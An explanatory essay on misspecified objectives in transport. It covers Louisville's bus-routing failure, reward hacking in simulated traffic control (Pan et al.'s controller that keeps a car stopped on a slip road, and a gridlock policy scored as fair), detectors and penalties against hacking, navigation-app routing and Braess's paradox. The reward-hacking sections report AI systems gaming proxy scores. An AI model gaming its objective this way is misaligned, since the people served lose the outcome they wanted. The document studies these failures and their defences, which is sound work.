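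Louisville's school district gave AlphaRoute a list of every student entitled to a bus, without estimating how many would ride. About 62,700 students were eligible, but drivers counted only 51,109 riders in December 2023. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which has a similar number of eligible students, assigns more students to some buses than there are seats, because some never turn up. Better ridership data might have let Louisville do the same and free some buses.

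### The disputed stops

AlphaRoute blamed much of the disruption on stops that the district added after receiving the routes. The number of stops rose from 33,363 to 38,389, and AlphaRoute said staff had not properly adjusted the timings. Superintendent Marty Pollio agreed that staff had not allowed enough time and said they had added stops as new students enrolled and parents asked for changes.

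The auditors reply that many of the additions corrected omissions in AlphaRoute's plan. They estimate that about 3,000 were for students who had been allowed to stay at their old schools, 1,250 for students with only a morning or afternoon stop, and 200 for two schools that were mostly missing. With smaller categories such as daycare centres, the estimates add up to 5,018 of the 5,026 extra stops. That leaves only eight stops for the new enrolments and parents' requests that Pollio described, so the breakdown is probably less certain than it looks. The auditors also write that neither AlphaRoute nor the district could say how many stops were added for each reason.

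John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told LPM News that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students had lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He also said the company delivered a complete plan in May, and that the district then asked for another and sent new student data only in mid-June. Emails confirm that a district manager sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June. Prismatic replied in LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations.

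Hanlon also says Prismatic has a conflict of interest because it advises school districts on routing. Prismatic says it does not sell algorithms or routing software. The district accepted 16 of 17 recommendations, according to LPM News' *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*, but objected to how the lead auditor, Tatia Prieto, presented them to the school board. It also rejected her claim that there was still time in March 2024 to fix the routes without cutting transport to magnet schools, which draw students from across the district.

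### Bad requirements and bad management

More time and training could not have fixed a plan that gave buses half the time they needed to load passengers. The timings, the broad 40-minute allowance and the incomplete rules for walking to stops were faults in the specification, and even a perfect optimiser would have produced poor routes from them. If the auditors are right about the missing students, the data was also faulty.

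The district's management mistakes would have put even a good plan at risk. It made three large changes at once and received the final routes less than a month before school began. It had not checked references properly, although Columbus and Cincinnati had already had trouble with AlphaRoute. Drivers got unfamiliar route sheets of more than 30 pages, instead of about 12, with no extra time to practise. District leaders went ahead even though, several days before opening, they had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

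Some failures belong to both categories, because a more careful specification would have required better management. District leaders largely excluded their own transportation department from the planning, so the people most likely to recognise an unrealistic boarding time saw the routes only in July. Prieto (2024) told Kentucky legislators in *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* that communications with the vendor "left out important considerations".

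Changing the spreadsheet would not have ended the driver shortage. Prismatic Services roughly calculated that 500 buses and three start times might have been enough, but this assumed that runs would fit into the time available. The district's new operations chief insisted that staff had already trimmed about as much as they could. With realistic timings, the district might have found in early 2023, before the school board approved the new start times that March, that the available drivers could not meet every requirement. The board could then have decided which requirement to relax, instead of facing that choice in April 2024, when it approved cuts to transport for magnet schools.

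## When the system scores well and the service gets worse

The Louisville bus plan made heavy use of a 40-minute allowance because nothing in the requirements discouraged it. Reinforcement learning can take this much further, because a system that tries millions of actions in a simulator may find a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the objective. Researchers call this reward hacking. The fault lies in the reward function, since the system is doing what the function rewards.

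### The car that stopped merging

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a clear example from a simulated motorway, where cars from a slip road have to merge into traffic. The simulation uses Flow, a program for studying self-driving cars among human drivers, which runs on the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the cars follow a standard mathematical model of human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible but brakes when the car in front gets too close. A neural network controls the few self-driving cars. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls, and of the cars immediately ahead and behind, and chooses how hard that car accelerates or brakes.

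The true goal was short commutes with little acceleration, because accelerating wastes fuel. Pan and colleagues trained the network on a proxy that replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars. They repeated the training with networks of different sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

Small neural networks learned to merge the car onto the motorway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger ones learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road. The drivers on the motorway, who were far more numerous, no longer had to brake for it, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer, because the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

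Some invented numbers show why this scores well. If 20 cars all drive at 24 metres per second, their average speed is 24. If one car stops and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average is

(19 × 30 + 0) / 20 = 28.5

The score has gone up by almost a fifth, though one car never arrives. A smaller gain for the other drivers would also have been enough, because stopping the car raises the score once they exceed about 25.3 metres per second. With 100 cars instead of 20, they need only 24.3, so on a busier motorway the score favours stopping a car for a smaller benefit to each of the others.

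Average commute time reveals the problem only if it includes the stuck car. Suppose 20 cars each take 50 seconds to travel a stretch of road. After the change, 19 of them take 40 seconds and one gets stuck. An engineer who averages only completed trips sees an improvement from 50 seconds to 40. If she also counts the stuck car's time until the simulation ends after ten minutes, the average is 68 seconds. In Mundane and colleagues' experiment, the controller with the longest waits also had the shortest travel times, probably because only completed trips were counted.

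Average speed can be a good reward. It was the best of the 12 that Cabrejas Egea and colleagues tried at a junction in Greater Manchester. Whether a proxy is safe depends on the road and on what the system can control, so a good record at one site is weak evidence that the proxy will be safe at another.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty objectives into three kinds, all easy to reproduce at the invented junction. An objective with the wrong weights has the right goals but misjudges their importance. If the council thinks a second of pedestrian delay should count four times as much as a second of anyone else's, but the developer weights them equally, the computer picks plan B instead of plan C. An objective with the wrong concept measures something other than the goal. Measuring vehicle delay instead of person delay, for example, leads to plan A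 instead of plan B. An objective with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too few places or for too short a time. Counting delay only on the main road also leads to plan A.

Average speed in the merge is a wrong concept. Pan and colleagues tried three other faulty objectives on simulated roads, including a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one:

| Kind of error | What was wrong with the objective | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
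|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Concept | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the two objectives with wrong weights did damage, so the kind of error does not predict the harm. Pan and colleagues also built five faulty objectives for other tasks, such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. With two of the five, the true reward fell as the networks grew.

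The sudden changes are more worrying than the count. In all three harmful traffic cases, the behaviour shifted abruptly once the networks passed a certain size, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a term from physics. An engineer who tested a series of small networks and extended the trend would have expected the next one to merge a little better, and would not have predicted the drop.

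The precision of control mattered as well as size. In another traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the network the same and rounded its chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. A hardware upgrade that lets a controller act more precisely could therefore make a service worse even if the software's objective doesn't change.

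### Looking for bad control rules

If the true goal is hard to measure, an operator needs another way to notice that a controller has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues tested a simple method that starts from a trusted control rule, one that people have checked and found acceptable though not excellent. A detector runs the new rule in the simulator and regularly compares its actions with those the trusted rule would take in the same situation. A large difference counts as a warning.

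They scored each detector by how often it gave a higher warning to a bad rule than to an acceptable one, over all possible pairs. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent and tossing a coin scores 50. The table gives the results for two detectors, one using the average difference between the rules over a run and the other using the range from smallest to largest:

| Road and kind of error | Rules tested | Bad rules | Average difference | Range of difference |
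|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, concept | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |

On the merge where the car stops forever, the first detector did little better than chance. The second did better there but was almost as poor on the merge where the objective had the wrong scope. An operator who doesn't know what kind of mistake the objective contains can't tell which detector to use.

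The numbers are also less precise than they look. Pairing each of the seven bad rules with each of the other three gives only 21 pairs, so the gap between 81.0 and 76.2 per cent is a single pair. One of the researchers decided which rules were bad by comparing their true rewards. The test left out any rule that was hard to classify, but a real operator would have to judge those too.

A more basic weakness of the method is that a much better controller also behaves differently from the trusted one, so it can trigger a warning too. Someone still has to check the road to see whether the change is good.

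### What correlation does and does not predict

One possible explanation is that average speed was a poor proxy, and that a careful developer would have chosen a measure that rises and falls with the true goal. Pan and colleagues checked this by calculating the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a control rule, first near the start of training and again when the proxy score was highest.

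Pairs of rewards with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking, and pairs with a negative correlation showed the most. Between these extremes, correlation predicted reward hacking poorly, because hacking also occurred where the two rewards were clearly positively correlated. The merge with average speed was the only environment in this test with a negative correlation.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied the same merge and found a positive correlation. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on who is driving, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured it with a control rule that imitates human drivers. When people drive normally, a jam lowers everyone's speed and lengthens everyone's journey, so the two measures move together. The correlation breaks down when a system learns to hold a car on the slip road, which hardly any human driver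 would tolerate.

A traffic department could find in ten years of records that higher average speeds always went with shorter journeys, and still end up with a system that raises average speed by holding a driver on a slip road indefinitely. No driver in those records had waited like that, so the records can't show whether average speed is still a good measure of service when one does.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparison with an ordinary way of behaving, which they call the base policy. A measure counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy does. For a city, the natural base policy is the service it already has. If new traffic signals work better than the old ones but fall short of the best possible, that is not reward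 hacking in this sense.

The definition is useful because it separates failure from imperfection and excludes objectives that were never sensible. But it compares totals or averages. A controller that saves a thousand drivers ten seconds each and strands one pedestrian might pass because its total delay is lower than that of the old signals. Whether it counts as a failure depends on how much the true reward penalizes stranding her.

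### Staying close to ordinary driving

If the trouble starts when a system reaches situations that ordinary drivers never get into, one remedy is to make such situations costly. Laidlaw and colleagues train the system to maximise

proxy reward − λ × distance from ordinary behaviour

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance compares how much of the time the new rule and the ordinary one spend in each situation, taking each action. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the shares under ordinary behaviour and n₁, n₂ and so on are the shares under the new rule, the distance is

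√(n₁²/b₁ + n₂²/b₂ + … − 1)

Suppose human drivers on a slip road spend 1 per cent of their time standing still. A rule that raises this to 2 per cent has a distance of 0.1, and a rule that raises it to 50 per cent has a distance of 4.9. The penalty is therefore small for slight departures from human behaviour and large when a rule makes vehicles often do what people rarely do.

A common alternative penalises unusual actions without regard to the situations they lead to. This can miss gradual changes, because a driver who brakes only a little more than usual at every moment will eventually come to a stop. These are the results on the merge, in thousands, where a score closer to zero means shorter commutes:

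| Control rule | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Imitation of human driving | −2.28 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on speed alone was 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the penalty, training on the same faulty objective did better than human-like driving and came fairly close to training on the true reward. The simpler penalty on actions worked almost as well on this road, but in the insulin task it failed to improve on ordinary treatment, while the fuller penalty clearly succeeded.

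The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. At half the best value, the median of five runs was still good, but the results varied so widely that at least one run must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of the best value, the median was −54.35, almost as bad as having no penalty. The table shows results for the best λ in each case, which the researchers identified using the true reward, but an operator who could calculate the true reward for every candidate would have less need of a proxy.

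There is a partial answer to this. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable strength is

λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy. If r is 0.8, λ is 0.6σ. If r is only 0.6, λ rises to 0.8σ. A city could estimate r by carefully measuring what it cares about for a few weeks under its present signals, which is far easier than measuring it under every new controller. If the penalised score then improves on the existing service, the true reward has improved as well. The proof gives no assurance that such an improvement can be found, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better rule exists but the formula cannot confirm it.

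For a public service, the larger difficulty is that ordinary behaviour can already neglect some people. Suppose the invented junction already runs plan A, under which pedestrians wait 80 seconds. A penalty for departing from current practice would discourage new kinds of neglect, such as abandoning a car, but it would equally discourage a switch to plan C and so preserve the existing neglect of pedestrians.

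A hard limit is another option, but the engineer has to anticipate how the system could get around it. If the engineer forbids cars from stopping for more than ten seconds, the car on the slip road can creep forward at a tenth of a metre per second, and the average speed stays at 28.5. A limit on the time between reaching the slip road and joining the motorway would work. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that, in general, limits move the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the limits.

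### Turning a description into a reward

Many objectives go wrong because the people who know what a service is for cannot write a reward function, so whoever writes it has to guess. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method called EARS that is meant to address this problem. It produces a reward function without running a simulator or a real system, which would be an advantage wherever trials are slow or dangerous.

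Two language models hold a structured conversation about the task, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few quantities the system could measure, write a short program for each, and guess the range of values each might take. EARS then invents outcomes by choosing values within those ranges. For a motorway, one outcome might have a high average speed with many cars driving too close together, and another might have a lower speed with safer gaps. A person or a language model says which outcome is better, and after many such comparisons EARS calculates the weights that fit the answers. It asks about the pairs it is least certain about given the answers so far. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two quantities, which makes them easier to compare.

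Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to compare traffic scenes, but their scenes came from a simulator. The outcomes in EARS don't have to be physically possible.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged a reward function by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the ranking from a known true reward. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. They tested two true rewards for self-driving cars on a motorway. Language models made the comparisons from a written description. As an alternative, the researchers gave a language model the same description and asked it to write the reward function directly.

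When the true reward was average speed, both approaches did very well. From a description that a careful official might write, EARS scored 0.95 and direct writing 0.94. When the true reward combined speed with safe distances between cars, both did badly. Even with a very detailed description based on the true reward's code, EARS scored 0.20 and direct writing 0.17. With the more realistic description, EARS did worse than direct writing, which scored 0.27. The extra detail evidently didn't help the language model that wrote the reward directly.

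EARS looked much stronger on the insulin task. With the realistic description, it scored 0.85 on one true reward and 0.89 on the other, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 for direct writing. It may therefore be a useful drafting tool, but on the motorway it succeeded with the easier of two objectives.

That easier objective, average speed, is the one that left a car on the slip road. A near-perfect score in this test means that EARS reproduced average speed faithfully, so a council that asked for average speed would get it. The method can help when an official's wishes are sound and the formula is faulty, but it can't help much when the official's own description contains the error, unless one of the language models happens to mention the missing goal in the opening conversation.

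Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any controllers on the rewards that EARS produced, because doing so would have taken too much computing. They argue that ranking a large and varied set of runs is a strong test of a reward function in its own right. But the runs came from systems in training on the true reward, so they probably included few of the strange tactics that a system might discover while training on a slightly different one. The merge experiments suggest that two rewards that otherwise agree tend to disagree on such tactics. No human stakeholders took part, and it is unclear whether a bus passenger or a councillor could sensibly compare outcomes that could never happen.

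### Goals the simulator cannot compute

Sometimes everyone agrees on the goal, but the simulator used for training cannot calculate it. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (September 2026) examine this problem for traffic signals in *Sim2Signal*. They trained controllers in a simulator called CityFlow, then tested them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. The tests covered ten road networks, each with one to 16 signals, based on five places in the United States, Germany and China. They also studied other differences between training and use, including faulty sensors, delayed signal changes and unfamiliar driving.

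In SUMO, each controller faced one of four hidden objectives, all of which add up costs with these weights:

| Emphasis | Weights |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Queues 1, delay 1, waiting 0.5 |
| Emissions | Queues 0.5, carbon dioxide 2 |
| Fairness | Queues 0.5, waiting 1, unequal service 2 |
| Safety | Queues 0.5, near-crashes 2 |

CityFlow has no model of emissions and does not count near-crashes, so no controller could learn about them directly. A near-crash here means that a car would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. A car 12 metres behind another and going 10 metres per second faster would take 1.2 seconds, so it counts. (The status of the fairness measure is less clear, because the paper describes it in one place as hidden from the training simulator and in another as computable in both.)

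Al Rafi and colleagues compared each controller with one trained in SUMO on the hidden objective itself. The controllers that had never encountered the hidden objective did worse on every network and under all four objectives, including the efficiency objective, which contains nothing that CityFlow lacks. Features missing from CityFlow therefore cannot explain all of the loss. Another likely cause is that the comparison controller had trained in the simulator used for the test.

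They then tried three remedies, each limited to 100 hour-long episodes in SUMO. After each episode, the system received its total score on the hidden objective but not the breakdown. The first remedy tried a fixed set of weights on the goals that CityFlow can calculate, and the second searched for good weights step by step. Both usually did worse than making no change. The third trained several simple controllers on one goal each, used their scores to estimate the hidden weights, and trained again with those estimates. Only the third improved on the original controller, but it could not have done worse, because it kept that controller as a candidate and deployed whichever scored best.

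That precaution is worth copying, since a city that replaces its signals can usually keep the old settings and go back to them. The estimated weights are harder to rely on. Knowing that a city cares about near-crashes does not let a simulator count them, so the controller is again working from a proxy and can reduce near-crashes only by reducing things that tend to occur with them, such as queues.

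The results come from one training run per case, and the simulations contain no pedestrians. The gap between two simulators may also differ in size from the gap between a simulator and a real street.

### Gridlock as fair service

Al Rafi and colleagues made a mistake in designing the test that may be more instructive than the results. Their fairness measure is a penalty equal to the largest difference in vehicles served between any two approaches where cars are waiting. If one approach gets 600 cars through and another gets 540, the penalty is 60. If the junction is gridlocked and each approach gets five cars through, the penalty is zero.

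The first version of the objective combined this measure with queue length. A controller that caused gridlock scored better on it than one that shared green time fairly. Al Rafi and colleagues then added a penalty for waiting time, which becomes enormous in gridlock, and report that causing gridlock no longer earns a better score.

This is another form of plan D's levelling-down problem, so the earlier objection matters in practice. The queue term should have prevented it but was too weak. People studying faulty objectives wrote one by accident, even though the measure and the weight on queues both seemed reasonable.

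### From simulators to streets

Most of the other evidence in this area is more artificial. Pan and colleagues designed their nine objectives to be faulty. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would occur without their remedy, which is a fair way to test a remedy but doesn't measure how often one is needed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues borrowed their tasks and true rewards from the 2022 study, which means much of this research depends on the same few simulations. Together these studies show that reward hacking can happen on simulated roads and roughly how it happens, but they don't estimate how common it would be in a city.

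The problem looks less contrived when it arises by accident, as it did with the gridlock. In another accidental case, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton trained a controller with equal weight on vehicles and pedestrians, and it practically stopped serving pedestrians. Both cases also occurred in simulators, so no real travelers were delayed.

None of these four studies documents reward hacking by a traffic system in public use. Pan and colleagues mention YouTube, where recommendations optimized for watch time harmed users' satisfaction. That was a real service with many users, but they could close it. The Louisville bus plan is a closer match, but it is a doubtful example because the unrealistic boarding times did at least as much damage as the broad allowance.

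Real cases could also go unnoticed. In the experiments, the researchers wrote down the true reward as well as the proxy, so they could measure the harm. A city that had a formula for everything it wanted from a junction would use that instead of a proxy. If it measures only average speed, a controller that works and one that exploits the proxy look the same in its reports, and the city has to rely on drivers stuck on the slip road to complain, which they may not do. Real drivers would also eventually turn round or force their way in, so the outcome would differ from the simulation and might be worse.

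### Whether stronger optimisers make it worse

The main reason to worry about stronger optimisers is Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable systems often got higher proxy scores and lower true rewards. Larger networks and longer training each had this effect in at least one task, while finer control and better information lowered the true reward without clearly raising the proxy score. The reasoning is that a weak optimiser misses most of the loopholes in an objective, along with most of the good plans, and a strong one finds more of both.

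But larger networks did no harm with four of the nine faulty objectives, although longer training did harm with one of those four. A better optimiser improves results on both the proxy and the true goal when the two require the same skills. In a video game where the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully and also scored more points, which was the true goal.

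Strong optimisers can also expose errors before anyone gets hurt. Researchers learned of a bug in that video game when some of the networks used it to freeze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. Al Rafi and colleagues likewise learned of a mistake in their objective when the gridlock controller exploited it, and they corrected the objective before running their published tests.

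An operator could do this on purpose before using a new objective. It could train the strongest available system on that objective in a simulator for much longer than usual, then ask people who know the junction to watch for behavior that scores well but that no sensible engineer would allow. If they find any, the operator can correct the objective and repeat the test.

Using computing power this way seems better than hoping that a weak controller will stay harmless. Suppliers update their software, and given the sudden changes in the merge experiment, a successful pilot with a small network is little evidence of how a larger one trained on the same objective will behave. Operators should therefore retest the system with each upgrade and add an entry to their records, such as the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose.

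This kind of testing can reveal only errors that show up in the simulation. If the simulator leaves out pedestrians, a controller trained on vehicle delay could keep 200 people an hour waiting at the kerb of the invented junction, and the engineers would not see the problem during testing.

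## Which places, times and reactions the objective counts

Every simulation and every objective covers a limited area and period. Moving a harm outside those limits improves the score without removing the harm. Under plan B, the 100 side-street drivers at the invented junction wait 40 seconds each, or 4,000 seconds an hour. Suppose the signals one street further back hold them for 50 seconds instead, so that they reach the junction just as their light turns green. The junction's score improves by 4,000 seconds, although the drivers now lose 5,000. The objective that measured speed only near the motorway merge had a similar fault.

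### Through traffic in Fremont

Navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps usually choose the quickest route for the driver. The calculation does not include the people who live along the route. Fremont, California, lies between the jobs of Silicon Valley and the cheaper housing further east, so many commuters pass it on Interstate 680. In a test described in ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*, Google Maps suggested a route off the freeway and through the town that would cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes. According to the City of Fremont's *Taming Traffic in Fremont*, about 40 per cent of the cars on one stretch of Mission Boulevard were only passing through.

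The city banned certain turns at peak times in four neighbourhoods, and police fined drivers who ignored the signs. The city also shared information with Waze, which took the shortcuts out of its routes. The city's follow-up studies found that cut-through traffic had fallen by 70 to 90 per cent, though its newsletter does not give the counts behind those figures.

Hans Larsen, Fremont's public works director, told Government Technology that many of those drivers still left the freeway but now stayed on the main streets. The city then retimed the signals there to slow traffic, so that leaving the freeway would save no time, and Larsen says traffic on those streets fell by roughly half. Because the retiming slowed traffic on purpose, it would count as a failure under almost any objective in the signal-control literature.

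Fremont's published figures also leave out any added delay for two groups of drivers. Commuters who stay on the freeway may queue there for longer, and residents who drive on the main streets face the same slower signals as everyone else.

Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near the George Washington Bridge, had less success. *POTs* (2018) estimated that Waze would start sending drivers through the town when highway speeds fell to about 31 mph. Changes to Leonia's streets could lower that threshold to 26 mph, or to 19 mph if the town accepted a 75 per cent increase in travel times. Leonia instead closed certain streets to non-residents at rush hour. The state's transportation commissioner rejected the closures, and an appeals court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). She found that the closures would create more traffic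 problems, and that the state's traffic counts did not show that Leonia's traffic came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through.

Better optimisation does not necessarily spare residential streets. Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021), in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, simulated a day of traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area with three ways of choosing routes. These are the results for San José:

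| Result on residential streets | Each driver minimises own time | Routes minimise total time | Routes minimise total fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all miles driven | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Delay (vehicle-hours) | 62 | 41 | 900 |
| Share of all delay | 0.58% | 0.73% | 4.5% |

The shares imply that minimising total time roughly halved delay across the city, while minimising fuel nearly doubled it. Under the fuel-saving routes, the share of schools close to heavy or fairly heavy traffic also doubled from 9 per cent. The estimated number of highway accidents fell sharply, but Kuncheria and colleagues did not estimate accidents on other roads, so their accident figures left out any car that moved from the highway to a street beside a school.

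The result is more favourable if the objective counts only disadvantaged districts, many of which are near highways. These districts had 32 per cent of San José's residents but 55 per cent of its delay when drivers chose their own routes, and their traffic fell under both alternatives. A council might therefore welcome the fuel-saving routes if it looked only at these districts, though it would probably reject them if it looked only at residential streets.

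### From the next green light to the next decade

The planning horizon is how far ahead a system counts the consequences of its actions. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a self-driving car may slam on the brakes just before a stop sign if its horizon is too short, or crawl along to save fuel for a jam miles ahead if its horizon is too long.

Traffic signals have the same problem. Changing the lights takes a few seconds in which nobody moves, so a controller whose objective covers only those seconds would count the delay from a change but none of the benefit, and would never change the lights. Discounting shortens the horizon gradually. With the earlier γ of 0.9 and a decision every five seconds, a second of waiting ten minutes from now counts as much as about three millionths of a second of waiting now, while with a γ of 0.99 it counts as much as about 0.3 seconds.

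Road and railway planners discount future benefits for each year of delay. At 3 per cent a year, an hour saved 30 years from now counts as about 25 minutes saved today, and at 7 per cent as about 8 minutes. The higher rate favours retiming signals this year over digging a metro tunnel that opens in ten years. People can defend discounting because future travellers will probably be richer, but waiting in the rain does not become less unpleasant just because it happens later.

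Judging a traffic signal controller over a decade instead of an hour can also reverse the verdict on it. Suppose a controller gives the main road more green time. Within the hour, drivers save time and pedestrians lose some. Over ten years, some of the pedestrians may start to drive, the bus may lose passengers and trips, and a few drivers may move further out because the journey has become bearable. The hourly score omits these later changes. Gilbert and colleagues use the term exo-feedback for changes in the world outside a system that result from what the system does.

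Having the controller plan further ahead is a doubtful remedy. A system rewarded for low total delay over several years could learn to drive pedestrians away with long waits, since people who stop coming add no delay. It seems safer for the controller to plan minutes ahead and for people to review its effects every year or so, using measures that include the pedestrians who stopped coming.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

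Drivers react much sooner than that by changing route. At a user equilibrium, each driver takes the route that is best for her given what everyone else does, so nobody can save time by switching. Theo Cabannes, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described how Fremont approaches one in ABC7 News' *Navigating through the politics of Fremont traffic*: the shortcut fills up until drivers do better by staying on the highway. The system optimum is the set of routes with the smallest total travel time, which means the smallest sum, over all roads, of

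drivers on the road × minutes each of them takes

The two can differ because a driver feels her own delay and ignores the delay she adds to others. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that the difference can make a new road harmful. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes:

- North: a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, then a wide road that always takes 45 minutes.
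- South: a wide road that always takes 45 minutes, then a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes.

The drivers split evenly, and each takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a shortcut that takes no time, from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. The first driver to try it takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Eventually all 4,000 use both narrow roads, and each takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes alone, because replacing either narrow road with a wide one would make the trip 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The shortcut therefore adds 15 minutes to every driver's trip.

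With only 2,000 drivers, the same shortcut would cut the journey from 55 minutes to 40. A planner therefore cannot tell whether a link is good or bad by looking at the map or testing it in light traffic. Software that scores candidate roads on the assumption that drivers keep their present routes would count only the first driver's 40-minute journey.

Simulations of real cities show a milder version of the problem. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) finds that in Florence, Milan and Rome, navigation apps reduce carbon emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic, they reduce emissions when few drivers use them, but the benefit shrinks, disappears or reverses as more do. Changing the app's goal from minimising travel time to minimising emissions does not by itself solve this. According to the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time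 marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, Google Maps has minimised each driver's own emissions, which can create congestion that raises emissions per mile.

### Asking some drivers to go the long way

Braess's shortcut would help slightly if only 500 drivers took it. They would need 45 minutes each and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, which gives the lowest possible average, 64.7 minutes. But each of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by taking it too, so somebody would have to keep them off the shortcut.

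Whether limiting the shortcut to 500 drivers is fair to the others depends on the comparison. The others' trips are 12.5 minutes shorter than if everyone could use the shortcut, 22.5 minutes longer than those of the 500, and 2.5 minutes longer than if there were no shortcut. Closing it would give everyone a 65-minute trip, at a price of fairness of only half a per cent, so in this example a city should probably close it.

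Steering drivers may achieve more in a real city. The Register (2016) described research suggesting that congestion could fall by up to 30 per cent if a few drivers accepted slightly slower routes. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) ask whether anyone could manage road traffic across a whole system, as aviation manages airspace. Both work at Google, whose app could do some of the steering.

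The main objection is that a driver who opens a navigation app expects it to serve her. If it quietly sends her the long way, the company is using her time to benefit other people without asking. The reply is that she has no exclusive claim to the fast route. It is fast only while others stay off it, and by taking it she delays them and perhaps disturbs the people who live there. That is a good argument for a public rule that applies to every driver, like Fremont's turn bans, but it doesn't justify a secret instruction, particularly one that always slows the same people.

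Taking turns would partly answer the objection. If each driver got the shortcut one day in eight, everyone would average 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds less than with no shortcut. But the app would have to track drivers from day to day, occasional visitors might never get a turn, and on the other seven days any driver could still save 22.5 minutes by using the shortcut out of turn.

With road pricing, the city doesn't need drivers to obey instructions about which route to take. If everyone values time at £10 an hour, a £3.75 charge for the shortcut is equivalent to 22.5 minutes, and 500 drivers will choose to pay it. Counting the charge, though, every driver bears the equivalent of 67.5 minutes, which is worse than having no shortcut. The city collects £1,875, and if it returns 47p to each of the 4,000 drivers, everyone's total falls to the equivalent of 64.7 minutes, which is better than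 having no shortcut. If drivers' incomes differ, poorer drivers will tend to take the slow road every day, so the refund matters even more to them.

### Traffic that grows to fill the road

The number of drivers in Braess's example is fixed. In a real city, faster roads lead people to drive when they would otherwise have taken the bus, gone somewhere nearer or not travelled. Transport researchers call this induced demand.

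The best-known measurements of how drivers respond to new roads come from the United States. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) cites Duranton and Turner (2011) and Hymel (2019), who found that 10 per cent more road capacity brings roughly 10 per cent more driving. Adding capacity therefore hardly improves speeds.

Riehl and colleagues take this reaction as a reason to control existing roads better instead of building more. But signals that let more cars through per hour also add capacity, so some of their benefit should disappear in the same way. The effect is probably smaller, since few people will move house to save a few seconds at a junction. The studies of new roads do not measure this effect for signals.

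Suppose 1,000 drivers each take 30 minutes to cross a town, and new signals would cut this to 27 minutes if traffic stayed the same. If the objective is calculated with fixed demand, the total gain is 3,000 minutes. But if 50 more people start driving and the trip settles at 28.5 minutes, the original drivers gain only 1,500 minutes.

The newcomers also gain, which is the main reason to count extra trips as a benefit. One might now drive to see her mother, or take a better job across town. Calling a widened road a failure because it filled up again ignores these gains. Economists usually credit new travellers with half the time saving on average, because some were about to travel anyway and others only just found it worthwhile. Here that is 0.75 minutes each, or about 38 in total. The true gain is then roughly 1,540 minutes, about half the forecast.

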